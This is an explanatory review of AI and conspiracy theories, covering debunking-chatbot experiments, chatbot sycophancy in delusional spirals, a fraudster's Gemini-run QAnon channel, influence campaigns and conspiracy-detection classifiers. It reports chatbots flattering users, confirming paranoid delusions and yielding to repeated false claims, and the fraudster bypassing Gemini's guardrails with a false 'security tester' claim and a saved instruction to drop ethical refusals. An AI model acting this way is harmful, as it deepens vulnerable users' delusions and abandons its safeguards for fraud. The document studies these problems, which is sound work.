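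Telling participants in advance that the AI would try to change their minds did not increase the effect. The effect found in 2024 was still present two months later, when few people would remember what answer they thought the researchers wanted. Politeness may still inflate the ratings somewhat, but it probably doesn't explain most of the change.

### What remains after a successful conversation

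Most people who believe a conspiracy theory still believe it after an AI argues against it. In the GPT-5.2 experiment, average belief fell from 80.5 to 65.9, which is still well on the "true" side of the scale. The effect was nonetheless remarkable for one conversation, as 23 per cent of people who began above the midpoint ended below it, compared with 1.5 per cent of the control group.

A partial loss of confidence may be useful. In the bunking experiments, debunking made undecided people much less willing to post in favour of a theory. But a QAnon follower whose confidence falls from 95 to 80 might post as often as before, and these studies did not track what believers did after the survey.

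A believer's friends could also reverse the AI's effect. *Just the Facts* asked participants whether people close to them agreed with their theory. Among the quarter who reported the most agreement, the AI lowered belief by 7.3 points more than the control conversation did, compared with about 13 points for all participants. The researchers found no significant overall link between agreement and the size of the effect, so they conclude that the AI can also weaken beliefs shared by people close to the believer. The data do not rule out a smaller effect on these beliefs, and people whose whole social life revolves around QAnon were probably rare in the sample.

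### Distrust of AI

People who think technology companies belong to the cabal have little reason to trust those companies' chatbots. In a pooled analysis of 2,594 people from three experiments, *Just the Facts* found that the AI reduced belief more among people who trusted AI more, by about 2 points for each step up a seven-point trust scale. People with fairly low trust still lowered their belief by 10.7 points more than the control group.

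General distrust of AI may be less of an obstacle to persuasion than a belief that it is biased. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026) found that people who had reason to see a model as politically biased rated it as less persuasive and were less willing to let AI challenge their opinions again. QAnon influencers could presumably produce the same reaction by telling followers that a debunking chatbot works for the deep state.

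### Getting believers to talk

The most serious practical problem is that people have to start the conversation, whereas participants in these experiments had agreed to take a paid survey. They didn't know at sign-up that it would be about conspiracy theories, and few left when they found out, which suggests that believers don't generally refuse to discuss them. In the Trump experiment, though, 32 people quit during the debunking condition, compared with 3 in the control condition, which had about half as many people.

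Costello and colleagues accepted in 2024 that few entrenched believers were likely to seek out a debunking chatbot. At the response rate Chen and colleagues found for their political chatbot, about nine of every thousand believers shown an advertisement would start a conversation. If the AI worked as well as it did in the GPT-5.2 experiment, about two of those nine would change sides.

As an alternative, the researchers suggested bringing the argument to believers. Search engines could answer conspiracy-related searches with an AI summary, or AI accounts could reply to people who post false claims. The single-message result makes this more plausible, because a reply on social media does not require the other person to answer. However, participants in the experiment gave the AI their reasons, while a post such as "Trust the plan" contains almost no reasoning to answer. Unlike a private survey,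 a public reply may also embarrass someone in front of friends.

Field trials could settle much of this, but they seem to be scarce. A good trial would randomly choose which users of a real service see an offer to talk with an AI, then measure belief among everyone who saw the offer, including those who ignored it. The debunkbot.com data come closest to ordinary use, but they cover only people who chose to visit the site.

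### Limits of AI as a fact-checker

An AI that debunks conspiracy theories can also be wrong. The 2024 fact-check covered well-known theories that people have investigated for years, and the Kirk conversations show that a model can do much worse with recent news.

Another risk is that a chatbot may give in to a user who keeps repeating a false claim. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a test of seven models in which a user kept insisting on a false statement, such as that a square has five sides. The share of replies that agreed with the false claim ranged from 0.08 to 12.3 per cent across models, and some models alternated between accepting and rejecting it.

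Even a low rate of agreement can matter to someone who is looking for confirmation. If a model agrees in 12.3 per cent of its replies, and each reply is independent of the others, a believer who repeats a claim ten times has about a 73 per cent chance of getting at least one agreement (1 − 0.877¹⁰). At 0.08 per cent, the chance is less than 1 per cent. A screenshot of a single reply that agrees could reach many people who never see the rest.

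Dollman argued with the debunking AI himself about the theory that COVID-19 came from a laboratory. He thought that the AI spent too long responding to his points and gave vague answers when he pressed it for details. It gave its most convincing evidence only when he asked for the single fact most damaging to the theory.

His choice of theory also shows a problem with the AI's instructions. The AI had to persuade him that his belief in a laboratory origin was unsupported, even though such an origin is possible. Someone has to decide which beliefs an AI should argue against, and on open questions, a persuasive AI could make people more certain than the evidence justifies.

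## Cases of AI use by conspiracy promoters and believers

Researchers chose what the AI would argue for in the experiments, but in ordinary use its users choose, including fraudsters who want an audience and believers who want confirmation. Investigators have documented both uses, mostly through individual cases, which don't show how common either use is.

### A QAnon channel run for money

In May 2026, researchers at the security software company Trend Micro found the working files of a Russian-speaking fraudster who had posed for five years as a patriotic American on a Telegram channel aimed at QAnon followers and Trump supporters. According to Trend Micro's *One Man, One AI, One Fake Persona*, the files included his instructions to Google's Gemini and the scripts that published its replies. This is unusually strong evidence of AI use, which investigators often have to infer from the finished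 text.

He opened the channel on 6 February 2021, a month after the attack on the Capitol, when many QAnon followers were moving to Telegram. For the first two years he mostly forwarded posts from two other channels that promoted dubious cryptocurrencies, including a supposedly gold-backed rouble. From January 2023 he posted links to ordinary news stories along with a few QAnon keywords, such as "White Hats", a term for military insiders supposedly fighting the deep state. He started using AI-generated images in September 2025 and AI-written text in early 2026.

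His script gave Gemini a news story and told it to find the "hidden angle" and write in the "Q" style of early 2025. Q had not posted since 2022, so he was probably thinking of imitators. Gemini turned an NBC report about talks between Trump and Iran, for example, into a post about the cabal's propaganda arm "glitching". He could approve each post or let the script publish everything.

On the first night, the script posted every 20 minutes until morning, and Russian slang appeared in the English text. After he complained, Gemini changed the schedule so that the channel posted nothing between 3 and 6 a.m. Eastern time and posted a greeting at 7.

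He gradually wore down Gemini's guardrails. He told it that he was an authorised security tester, and it saved this claim in a file that it reloaded at the start of every session. Later he had it add an instruction to the file to carry out requests without ethical refusals. In the bunking experiments, too, most models promoted conspiracy theories for someone who could write their instructions.

### How the scheme was supposed to pay

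The fraudster called his subscribers "mammoths", Russian slang for people who are easy to cheat, and tried to make money from them in several ways. In September 2025 he offered them a cryptocurrency wallet with a welcome bonus of up to about $380. The download was really a remote-control program that gave him access to their computers. If they tried to import an existing wallet, a fake screen collected the secret phrase that unlocked it.

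He also planned a pump-and-dump, in which a promoter talks up the price of a nearly worthless asset and sells before it collapses. He advertised a token called HYPE for this scheme and asked Gemini how much one round would earn once the chatbot he was building for the channel had 5,000 active users.

The chatbot, launched in April 2026, posed as a terminal of the "Quantum Financial System", a secret computer network that some QAnon followers expect to replace the banks. Users got three free questions a day and earned more by recruiting others. Anyone who recruited 50 people became "Q-Prime" and could ask unlimited questions.

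Little of this worked. The chatbot was out of order when Trend Micro examined it, and the token scheme ended before it made much money. Trend Micro confirmed that he had emptied at least one victim's cryptocurrency wallets. In a separate business that did not depend on QAnon, he also broke into 29 website administrators' accounts, using Gemini to guess likely passwords. His costs were close to zero because he ran Gemini on access keys he had probably stolen.

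The channel had about 17,000 subscribers at the time of the investigation. Trend Micro attributes that audience to his use of Gemini, but the channel was already four and a half years old when the first AI images appeared. Without a subscriber count from before then, it is unclear whether AI attracted anyone. An earlier QAnon token scheme run by human promoters had a far larger audience, with 277,000 subscribers on one of its Telegram channels, according to Logically Facts.

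Trend Micro has a commercial reason to make such threats look serious, and its article ends by recommending its own products. It would therefore have little reason to invent a broken chatbot and a failed token, which makes these unimpressive results more believable.

Trend Micro also found no sign that the fraudster was working for Russia. About 6 per cent of the channel's messages mentioned Russia, Ukraine or related terms, but none argued for Russian interests. He seems to have chosen QAnon because he thought its followers would be easy to defraud.

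### Chatbot answers as proof

Michael Flynn, Trump's former national security adviser and a hero to many QAnon followers, called the theory "total nonsense" in a private phone call in 2021. The Daily Dot's *QAnon believers blown away by ChatGPT ‘proof’ conspiracy is real* (2024) describes how members of a QAnon message board used AI to explain away his remark. One of them asked ChatGPT how Flynn's denial could fit into "asymmetric psychological warfare". It replied that distancing himself from Q would give Flynn "plausible deniability" while he kept supporting the movement's "digital soldiers".

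Other members were delighted. One called ChatGPT's answer the most sensible explanation they had ever seen, and another wrote that Flynn's remark had made them angry until they realised he was doing what was necessary. But ChatGPT gave no evidence about Flynn's motives. The user had assumed that his denial might be a tactic and asked for reasons, and a chatbot can supply plausible reasons for almost anything. Auditors who ask chatbots whether a theory is true can miss this kind of exchange, because the user never asked whether QAnon was real.

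Another member then put the same question to Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok treated QAnon as a source of misinformation and suggested that Flynn might be trying to correct it. The board's members dismissed this answer and declared ChatGPT much better, so they were evidently willing to treat a chatbot as an authority only when its answers matched their beliefs.

Both answers are known only from what members posted, so earlier instructions or inconvenient passages may be missing. The Daily Dot does not report how many people read the thread. The members were already on a QAnon board, so ChatGPT did not introduce them to QAnon. At most, it helped them explain away a contradiction, as Q's followers had done without AI when John F. Kennedy Jr. failed to appear.

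Promoters with much larger audiences have also presented chatbot answers as evidence. Thomas and Schumann (2026) report in *Uncensored AI* on a chatbot of that name, which its makers advertise as free of censorship. NewsGuard found conservative influencers posting screenshots of its answers to support conspiracy theories. In one screenshot, the commentator Sulaiman Ahmed had asked who killed Charlie Kirk, and the chatbot answered that Israeli intelligence had. Others used it to support claims that Trump had staged attempts on his own life and that Democrats had rigged the 2020 election.

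The influencers had 3.4 million followers on X between them. Many of those followers may never have seen the screenshots.

When Thomas and Schumann tested the chatbot, it denied the Holocaust and described immigration to Europe as a deliberate plot by "globalist elites". But it sometimes gave a more balanced answer to a question that had earlier produced a conspiracy theory. An influencer could keep asking until it gave the answer they wanted, then post only that one. The same is possible with mainstream chatbots, though it would probably take more attempts. Grok, which the QAnon board had rejected for being too sceptical, now regularly draws criticism for spreading conspiracy theories.

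### Conversations that fed delusions

Some people have had much longer conversations with chatbots and come to believe that someone was plotting against them. Psychiatrists define a delusion as a belief that stays fixed despite contrary evidence. Many conspiracy theorists are stubborn too, but they usually share their theory with others, and it concerns public events. A man who thinks his relatives are poisoning him believes in a conspiracy, but his belief is not a conspiracy theory in the sense used for QAnon.

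The best-known case is Stein-Erik Soelberg's. Police say that Soelberg, a former technology worker in Connecticut, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over 'paranoid delusions'* (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025) describes several hours of videos in which he scrolled through his conversations with ChatGPT. It told him that he was not mentally ill and agreed that people were conspiring against him.

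His mother's estate is suing OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT told him delivery drivers, police officers and friends were agents working against him, and that names on soda cans were threats. The videos are strong evidence that ChatGPT encouraged his suspicions, but they do not show that he would have been harmless without it. The estate itself describes him as already unstable when he encountered the chatbot. He and ChatGPT do not discuss killing anyone in the public conversations, and the estate says that OpenAI has refused to hand over the rest. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking but did not respond to the specific allegations.

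A lawsuit against Google concerns a man named Gavalas who, according to Time, began using Gemini in August for shopping, writing and travel plans. The complaint alleges that within six weeks he was caught up in an imaginary plot involving federal agents and espionage, and was taking orders from Gemini to intercept a truck. He killed himself in October. The complaint gives one side's account, which a court has to test against the full record.

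*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old patient who believed that coded messages online were guiding him on a "mission". The idea resembles the decoding of Q drops, though nothing in the case connects him with QAnon. He already had these beliefs when he went to a clinic for treatment. After six weeks of medication with little improvement, his parents reported that he was spending most evenings alone with a chatbot. Those evenings may have made him worse or interfered with his treatment, but they seem unlikely to have started the illness.

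In many such cases, it is also unclear whether heavy chatbot use causes the illness or results from it. Someone who is becoming paranoid may withdraw from friends and talk to a chatbot instead, and those conversations may then deepen the illness. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of patients' use of chatbots, concludes that existing evidence cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. It also notes that "AI-associated psychosis" is not an established diagnosis.

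### Why a chatbot might make a delusion worse

Companies train chatbots partly on users' ratings, and users tend to prefer answers that agree with them. As a result, chatbots learn to flatter users and agree with them, which is known as sycophancy. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that sycophancy could mislead even someone who weighed evidence exactly as Bayes' rule requires.

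A simpler calculation shows how repeated agreement can raise a person's confidence. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that her employer is spying on her. She asks a chatbot about ten odd events at work, and each time it says that the event points to spying. If she assumes each answer is twice as likely when the spying is real as when it isn't, her odds double ten times, from 1 to 99 against to about 10 to 1 in favour, which makes her 91 per cent sure. But if the chatbot would have agreed with her whatever had happened, its answers are not evidence of spying, and her estimate should still be 1 per cent.

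*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined what chatbots wrote in 19 such cases. The logs contained 391,562 messages, too many to read closely, so the researchers had an AI label them and checked a sample by hand. The AI's labels matched those chosen by the majority of human reviewers 78 per cent of the time. The chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the conversation in more than a third of their messages, and sometimes dismissed evidence against the user's ideas.

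Few of these users had beliefs like QAnon's. Nine had developed pseudoscientific theories, such as a method of travelling faster than light, and nine discussed whether the AI was conscious. Only three felt that someone was watching them. One came closer to a conspiracy theory, believing that OpenAI was committing genocide against conscious machines.

All 19 users, or their families, had come forward because they believed a chatbot had done harm, and many belonged to a support group. The researchers also excluded logs that showed no sign of delusions. The study can therefore show what these conversations were like, but not how often chatbots behave this way with other people or whether these users would have become deluded anyway.

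### How common these conversations are

The Human Line Project, the support group through which some of those users came forward, had documented almost 300 cases by the time of the paper on sycophantic chatbots. The count includes only people who found the group, so it will rise as the group gets more publicity as well as when more people are affected.

Psychiatric records avoid some of this self-selection. Danish researchers searched the records of nearly 54,000 patients for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT", including misspellings. PsyPost reports that they found 181 notes about 126 patients and judged that chatbots had possibly harmed 38 of them, including 11 by worsening their delusions. Of all the patients whose records were searched, that is about one in 1,400 for possible harm of any kind and one in 4,900 for possibly worsened delusions.

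The true figures could be much higher, because doctors do not always ask about chatbots or write down the answer. They could also be lower if some of the 38 would have got worse anyway. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the study, calls the cases the tip of the iceberg in Aarhus University's *New research*, but the researchers stress that they have not shown causation. The number of such notes rose over time, which Østergaard attributes partly to greater awareness among staff. Some patients seemed to benefit from chatbots, for example by using them to understand their symptoms.

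*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, another case report, cites OpenAI's estimate that 0.07 per cent of its weekly users, or about 560,000 people, show signs of psychosis or mania. The estimate would include people who were ill before they used ChatGPT, so it is not a count of people ChatGPT has made ill, though it is sometimes taken as one. With so many such users, even a rare failure to respond well to them could affect many people.

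In the largest study, *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. In 0.076 per cent of them, or about one in 1,300, Claude did something that could seriously distort the user's view of reality, such as confirming a delusion. In 0.048 per cent, the user showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief.

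Neither percentage is specific to conspiracy theories. The most common subject was what other people were thinking or feeling, such as whether a former partner was still in love. In a group of about 50 conversations, users had come to believe in elaborate plots and similar ideas, including surveillance by intelligence agencies and vast financial frauds. Some sent angry messages to the supposed conspirators or ended relationships. Most still held the belief when the conversation ended.

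Claude seldom invented the story in the conversations that could distort a user's beliefs. More often the user brought a suspicion, Claude emphatically confirmed it, and the user built on the answer, so it is hard to tell how much of the belief came from the AI. A user who writes "this makes so much sense" may have been convinced already. But the classifier assessed only one conversation at a time, so it would have missed anyone who became convinced later.

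Sharma and colleagues also found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with at least moderate potential to distort their beliefs, values or actions. Participants in the bunking experiments likewise preferred the AI that argued for a conspiracy theory. A company that trains its chatbot to earn good ratings could therefore unintentionally make this problem worse.

### Profit, politics and state aims

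Three investigations from 2026, none of them about QAnon, give a better idea of how many people AI-made political content can reach. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* describes a network of channels that mixed real news with invented events, such as the destruction of a Ukrainian port. *Hundreds of fake pro-Trump avatars emerge on social media*, a New York Times investigation that Malaysia's The Star republished, covers artificial influencers who praise Trump. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* describes ChatGPT users in Russia who promoted a supposed research institute.

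| Case | Evidence of AI use | Audience | Apparent aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 YouTube channels (DFRLab) | Artificial presenters and leftover chatbot text in video descriptions | Over 1.8 billion views, almost 2 million subscribers | Probably advertising income |
| At least 304 TikTok accounts (The Star) | The same artificial people and captions on different accounts | Over 500,000 views for some posts | Unclear |
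| Accounts promoting the "International Burke Institute" (OpenAI) | OpenAI's records of what the users asked ChatGPT to write | Few views for most posts, 10,000 to 20,000 followers for most related Telegram channels | Improving Russia's image |

The YouTube total may include views of older videos made by people, because several channels existed before the network began mass-producing AI videos in 2025, the oldest since 2007. One channel accounted for more than a billion of the views. The channels changed subject together, from Armenia and Azerbaijan to Ukraine and later Iran, which suggests that their owners cared more about what was popular than about any cause. YouTube ran advertisements on the videos, but DFRLab could not establish whether the owners received any of the money.

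The pro-Trump accounts show that content is a poor guide to motive. Their posts looked like political campaigning, and Trump himself shared one from an artificial woman with more than 51,000 followers. But TikTok reviewed the accounts and concluded that spammers ran them to get engagement, with no sign of a covert influence operation. TikTok has an interest in that conclusion, and nobody has publicly identified the owners. "American Patriot" would also have looked like a political project from its posts alone.

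The Russian case is the clearest example of political aims abroad, though OpenAI did not link it to a particular government agency. The institute's website published a ranking of countries by "sovereignty" that favored Russia. Its operators used ChatGPT mainly for posts promoting the site. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the site and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere, which means much of the deception did not require AI. OpenAI judged the immediate impact to be limited, a finding that also reflects well on its own efforts to stop such campaigns.

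### Whether supply or demand is the limit

People who think the fear of AI misinformation is exaggerated argue that demand limits its reach. In their view, AI mostly adds to an already plentiful supply. Anyone who wants to read about the cabal can already find more than they could ever finish, and people who don't want to will ignore the additional material.

The QAnon evidence fits this argument fairly well. "American Patriot" used AI to produce posts around the clock but had a small fraction of the audience of an older scheme. The outdated post about Obama's secret server is another sign that the theory does not lack new writing. Believers on the message board also rejected Grok's answer as soon as it failed to give them what they wanted.

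The YouTube channels offer some support for the view that cheap content will matter. Most posts fail, whoever makes them, but producers can afford many failures when each post costs little. An executive at a company that makes artificial influencers estimated that each pro-Trump post cost $1 to $3. If a producer makes 1,000 videos at $2 each and only one succeeds, with 500,000 views, the whole effort costs $2,000, or 0.4 cents per view. At $100 a video, the same success would cost $100,000, or 20 cents per view, and few people would try it.

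Large numbers of accounts may also make an opinion look more popular than it is. One expert interviewed about the pro-Trump avatars thought this was their purpose, and the experiment on reworded #StopTheSteal and #Plandemic posts found a small effect of this kind. A billion views for AI videos may add fewer than a billion views for false claims, because the same people might otherwise have watched similar videos made by humans. In that case, AI has changed who gets the views and perhaps the advertising money, while the audience for falsehoods stays about the same size. To find out, researchers would need to measure everything a group of people watched before and after AI videos became common.

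Demand is a weaker limit on conversations with chatbots, because chatbots can supply personal confirmation that hardly existed before. A man who suspected his mother of poisoning him clearly wanted confirmation. Before chatbots, he could find plenty of material about poisoners, but no article confirming that his own mother was one. ChatGPT could respond to the details of his life within seconds, at any hour, for months.

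QAnon lies somewhere between these cases. Its main story is already available everywhere, so a machine-written drop adds little. But followers also have private doubts, such as why Flynn would call the theory nonsense, and a chatbot can answer those individually. In the past, followers had to wait for an influencer or another believer to come up with an excuse.

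## Studies of automated detection

Conversations with chatbots are mostly private, but many social media posts are public. There are too many posts for people to read, so companies that want to remove conspiracy theories and researchers who want to count them use software to sort the posts.

Detection software can be designed to find posts that promote a conspiracy theory, identify who wrote a post, or determine whether a machine wrote it. Success at one of these tasks doesn't help much with the others. "American Patriot" promoted QAnon with text from Gemini, while the AI text in the debunking experiments argued against conspiracy theories. A filter that removed all machine-written text would have removed both, but none of the human-written Q drops from 2018.

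### How to build a conspiracy classifier

To build a classifier, researchers first have people label several thousand posts as conspiratorial or not. They train a language model on most of these posts, adjusting it until its answers match the labels as closely as possible. They then test it on the rest, because a model can do well on its training posts just by memorising them.

Researchers can also classify posts by giving an existing language model a written question. *Conspiracy Theory Rabbit Holes Emerge via Interacting Contagions* (2026) first asked a small model whether tweets "endorse" the theory that China created and spread COVID-19, then tuned the prompt on labelled tweets. Prompting alone requires no training, but researchers still need labelled posts to check the model's answers.

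Precision is the share of flagged posts that are conspiratorial, and recall is the share of conspiratorial posts that the classifier flags. Suppose a test contains 100 conspiratorial posts and the classifier flags 80 posts, 60 of them correctly. Its precision is 75 per cent (60 of 80) and its recall is 60 per cent (60 of 100).

F1 combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which gives 0.67 in this example. A classifier that flags one conspiratorial post correctly and misses the other 99 has perfect precision but an F1 of 0.02. Many studies report macro F1, the average of the F1 for conspiratorial posts and the F1 for all other posts.

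### The main datasets

The Language of Conspiracy corpus, *LOCO* (2021), contains 23,937 conspiracy documents and 72,806 mainstream ones from 150 websites. It labels each document by its website, so an ordinary article on a conspiracy site counts as conspiratorial. Mompelat, Tian and colleagues, in *How “Loco” Is the LOCO Corpus?*, developed a scheme for checking which documents actually contain conspiracy language.

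PAN, a series of text analysis competitions, set a harder task in 2024. *Overview of the Oppositional Thinking Analysis PAN Task at CLEF 2024* (Korenčić, Chulvi and colleagues, 2024) describes 10,000 Telegram messages, half in English and half in Spanish, that all opposed mainstream views on COVID-19. Some only criticised the authorities, for instance over hospitals that dismissed unvaccinated nurses, while others blamed a secret plot. Classifiers had to distinguish the two kinds, so they couldn't succeed by flagging every angry message about vaccines.

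The 2026 competition at SemEval, an annual workshop on language software, used more than 4,100 statements from over 190 Reddit forums, which users had written to accompany links, images or videos. According to PsyCoMark's *Dataset Description*, native English speakers recruited through a paid survey site labelled the statements. *UCSC NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 10* (2026) reports that they answered "yes" 35.3 per cent of the time, "no" 46.6 per cent and "can't tell" 18.1 per cent.

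The competition accepted only yes or no answers, and its training data contained only posts with those labels. If the test data was built the same way, the scores don't cover the nearly one-fifth of posts that people found hardest to label.

Two smaller Telegram datasets show how much labellers can disagree. The two experts who labelled 2,000 messages for *Belief Is All You Need* (2025) agreed on 85 per cent of them. Students who labelled 2,077 messages for *Conspiracy Frame* (2026) had an average kappa of 0.41, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

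Two annotators with a kappa of 0.41 can still disagree often about which messages are conspiratorial. If each labels 20 per cent of messages conspiratorial, they agree on about 81 per cent of all messages, mostly because both say "no". When one flags a message, the other flags it only about 53 per cent of the time. A classifier trained on such labels has no clear standard to learn.

| Dataset | Texts | Share labelled conspiratorial | Best reported score |
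|---|---|---|---|
| *LOCO* | 96,743 web documents | 25% | Mainly a source of training data |
| PAN 2024, English | 5,000 Telegram messages | 34% | 0.84 (MCC) |
| SemEval-2026 | Over 4,100 Reddit statements | 43% of yes/no labels | 0.89 (macro F1) |
| *Belief Is All You Need* | 2,000 Telegram messages | 50% | 0.85 to 0.87 |

The PAN share comes from *A Counterfactual Graph Approach to Oppositional Narrative Analysis* (2026).

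### What the scores mean

PAN ranked its 82 teams by the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect answers and about 0 for guesses. The best scores were 0.84 in English and 0.74 in Spanish. If the best English system made both kinds of error equally often, it got about 73 of the 1,000 test messages wrong, including about 36 critical messages that it labelled as conspiracy theory. The winning team had added about 16,000 conspiracy documents from LOCO to its training data, so rough website labels can be useful.

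*mdok-style at SemEval-2026 Task 10* (Macko, 2026) gives an unofficial ranking of 52 submissions. Three scored between 0.86 and 0.89, and another 47 scored between 0.71 and 0.80. Macko's system, built on a model with 32 billion parameters (the model's adjustable numbers), scored 0.78. A model less than a sixtieth of that size scored 0.75, so using the larger model improved the score only slightly.

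Differences between communities also make detection harder. In *Among Us* (2026), a study of how conspiracy theorists write in ordinary Reddit forums, classifiers trained for a single community did up to 17 percentage points better than one trained on all of them.

A more powerful model does not necessarily perform better when given only simple instructions. In *AILS-NTUA at SemEval-2026 Task 10*, Spanakis, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2 a single prompt and got a macro F1 of 0.53 on 100 posts, where guessing would give about 0.5. At PAN in 2024, the much older DeepSeek V2 scored 0.78 in English with instructions alone, close to the 0.80 of the organisers' trained baseline. GPT-5.2 probably scored low because its distinction between discussing a theory and promoting it differed from that of the people who labelled the Reddit posts, not because it misread the posts.

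Spanakis and colleagues improved the result to 0.79 by showing GPT-5.2 similar labelled posts and running it four times, each in a different role, such as looking for signs that the author believed the theory or signs that they were only reporting it. A fifth run weighed the four answers. The system scored 0.75 on the final test and took about 29 seconds per post, compared with 5 for a single run. One copy would need 337 days to check a million posts, though a company could run many copies at once.

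### Mockery, debunking, slogans and real wrongdoing

Conspiracy theorists and the people who argue with them use the same names and phrases. Spanakis and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 often misclassified neutral reporting as belief, such as a sentence about an article which "claims that the earth is flat". Showing it posts that discussed conspiracy theories without endorsing them cut the rate of false alarms from 16 to 8 per cent.

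The rule for reported claims can't be simple, however. In their instructions, Spanakis and colleagues also warn that a post can promote a theory while attributing it to someone else, especially if it hints at suspicious coincidences. Someone who writes "people are saying the CIA destroyed the evidence" may be reporting a rumour or spreading it. Some datasets do separate mention from promotion. The tweets used in *ConspEmoLLM* (2024), for instance, have separate labels for those that promote a COVID-19 conspiracy theory and those that are only related to one.

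Mockery is even harder to classify, because a good parody looks like a sincere post. Spanakis and colleagues' system sometimes had difficulty with sarcastic remarks such as "Oh sure, and the earth is flat too!" A user's earlier posts or the rest of the thread would often show whether a remark was sarcastic, but the system processed only one post at a time. On r/Qult_Headquarters, where people discuss QAnon to debunk it, a classifier without that context could misclassify many sarcastic posts.

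Short posts cause both false positives and false negatives. *Classifying Conspiratorial Narratives At Scale* (2024) found that GPT flagged the headline "Michael Flynn Calls for Trump to Declare Martial Law" on the grounds that such a demand suggested a conspiracy. GPT missed a headline about an earthquake in Turkey hours after an attack in France, which the human labellers had read as hinting at a connection.

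The QAnon slogan "Trust the plan" names no plotters and makes no claim, so only a reader who knows the movement will recognise it. The SemEval posts were all between 160 and 1,000 characters long, so the competition did not test whether classifiers could recognise a short slogan on its own. A list of known slogans would catch this one, but it would also flag journalists quoting it and miss any new slogan that replaced it.

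In *Language Mutations Sustain the Persistences of Conspiracy Theories on Social Media*, Cheng, Quelle and Hale (2026) studied 446,829 posts about COVID-19 conspiracy theories over three years. They found that claims whose wording changed more were 27 per cent more likely to persist. This may be partly because claims that last longer have more time to change.

Criticism of real wrongdoing is the hardest case, because a classifier that sees only the text can't check whether an accusation is true. An accurate post about Nixon's hush money in the summer of 1972 would have described secret plotters, a cover-up and a deceived public, just like a post about Pizzagate. *An automated pipeline for the discovery of conspiracy and conspiracy theory narrative* (2020) compares the structure of Pizzagate with that of Bridgegate, a real plot in which allies of New Jersey's governor closed bridge access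 lanes to punish a local mayor. It suggests that conspiracy theories tend to join several unrelated areas of life through weak links, as Pizzagate joined party politics to a restaurant through supposed code words. Such links could serve as a warning sign, but two cases with known outcomes are little evidence for a general rule, and real plots can be sprawling too.

Korenčić and colleagues argue that labelling critics as conspiracy theorists could push them towards conspiracy groups, where they would find support. Their argument is plausible, but it is based on general theories about group identity rather than on a test of what happens to people whose posts a platform has mislabelled.

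### Why most flagged posts can be harmless

Conspiracy posts make up a much smaller share of ordinary social media than of these datasets, and this changes what a good score means. Suppose that 1 per cent of a million posts are conspiratorial. A classifier with 90 per cent recall and a 5 per cent false alarm rate would give these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiratorial | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
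| Not conspiratorial | 49,500 | 940,500 | 990,000 |
| Total | 58,500 | 941,500 | 1,000,000 |

Only 9,000 of the 58,500 flagged posts are conspiratorial, a precision of about 15 per cent. On a test in which half the posts were conspiratorial, the same classifier would have a precision of 95 per cent and an F1 of 0.92, higher than any team's in the SemEval ranking. On the million posts, its F1 is 0.26. Its error rates are the same in both cases, but it produces far more false positives on ordinary social media, where there are 99 harmless posts for every conspiratorial one.

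If a company automatically removed everything this classifier flagged, more than five in six of the removed posts would be harmless. To reach 90 per cent precision without missing more conspiracy posts, the company would have to cut the false alarm rate from 5 to about 0.1 per cent. It could instead remove only the posts the classifier is most certain about, but that would leave more conspiracy posts online. It could also have people check the flagged posts, but at 30 seconds each, that would take almost 490 hours for every million posts scanned, and the reviewers would disagree about many of the flagged posts.

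Searching for keywords first makes classification easier. Cheng and colleagues collected posts that matched terms from fact-checks, then used GPT-4o-mini to remove the irrelevant ones, which were 22 per cent of the total. If the other 78 per cent were conspiratorial, even the classifier in the example would have a precision of about 98 per cent on the collected posts. GPT-4o-mini had an F1 of 0.90 on a sample of 150 posts, but that score doesn't account for conspiracy posts that used none of the keywords, because the search didn't collect them.

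False alarms also distort estimates of how common conspiracy theories are. The classifier in the example flags 5.85 per cent of posts, nearly six times the true share. If researchers know its error rates, they can correct for this:

true share = (flagged share − false alarm rate) ÷ (recall − false alarm rate)

This gives (0.0585 − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05), or 1 per cent. However, a small error in the assumed false alarm rate can change the estimate substantially. If the true rate is 5.5 per cent and the researchers still assume 5, they will estimate 1.6 per cent. If it is 4 per cent, they will estimate a share below zero. Error rates vary between communities, so mistakes of this size are quite possible.

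Reach is harder to estimate than the number of posts, because a few posts get most of the views. If a classifier wrongly flags a popular news report about QAnon, all its readers are counted as having seen a conspiracy theory. A more cautious approach is to report a minimum. In *Conspiracy Theories and Where to Find Them on TikTok*, Corso, Pierri and de Francisci Morales (2024) used 1.5 million American videos to estimate a lower bound on how many conspiracy videos users posted each month. It was several hundred in some months and reached 1,000 at its highest. This estimate doesn't show how many people watched the videos.

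### Who wrote the Q drops

Cafiero and Camps gave only the first names and initials of the two people whose writing best matched Q's. A 2022 New York Times report, republished in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser as *Who is behind QAnon?*, identifies them as Paul Furber, a South African software developer and technology journalist who was among the first to promote Q, and Ron Watkins, who ran 8chan. Both deny writing as Q.

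Cafiero and Camps tested their classifier by removing one 1,000-word sample of a candidate's writing, training it on the rest and using it to identify the author of the removed sample. They repeated this for all 282 samples in their larger collection, and the classifier was right 98 per cent of the time. It correctly attributed all 74 of Furber's samples and all 43 of Watkins's, but wrongly assigned three other people's samples to Furber and one to Watkins.

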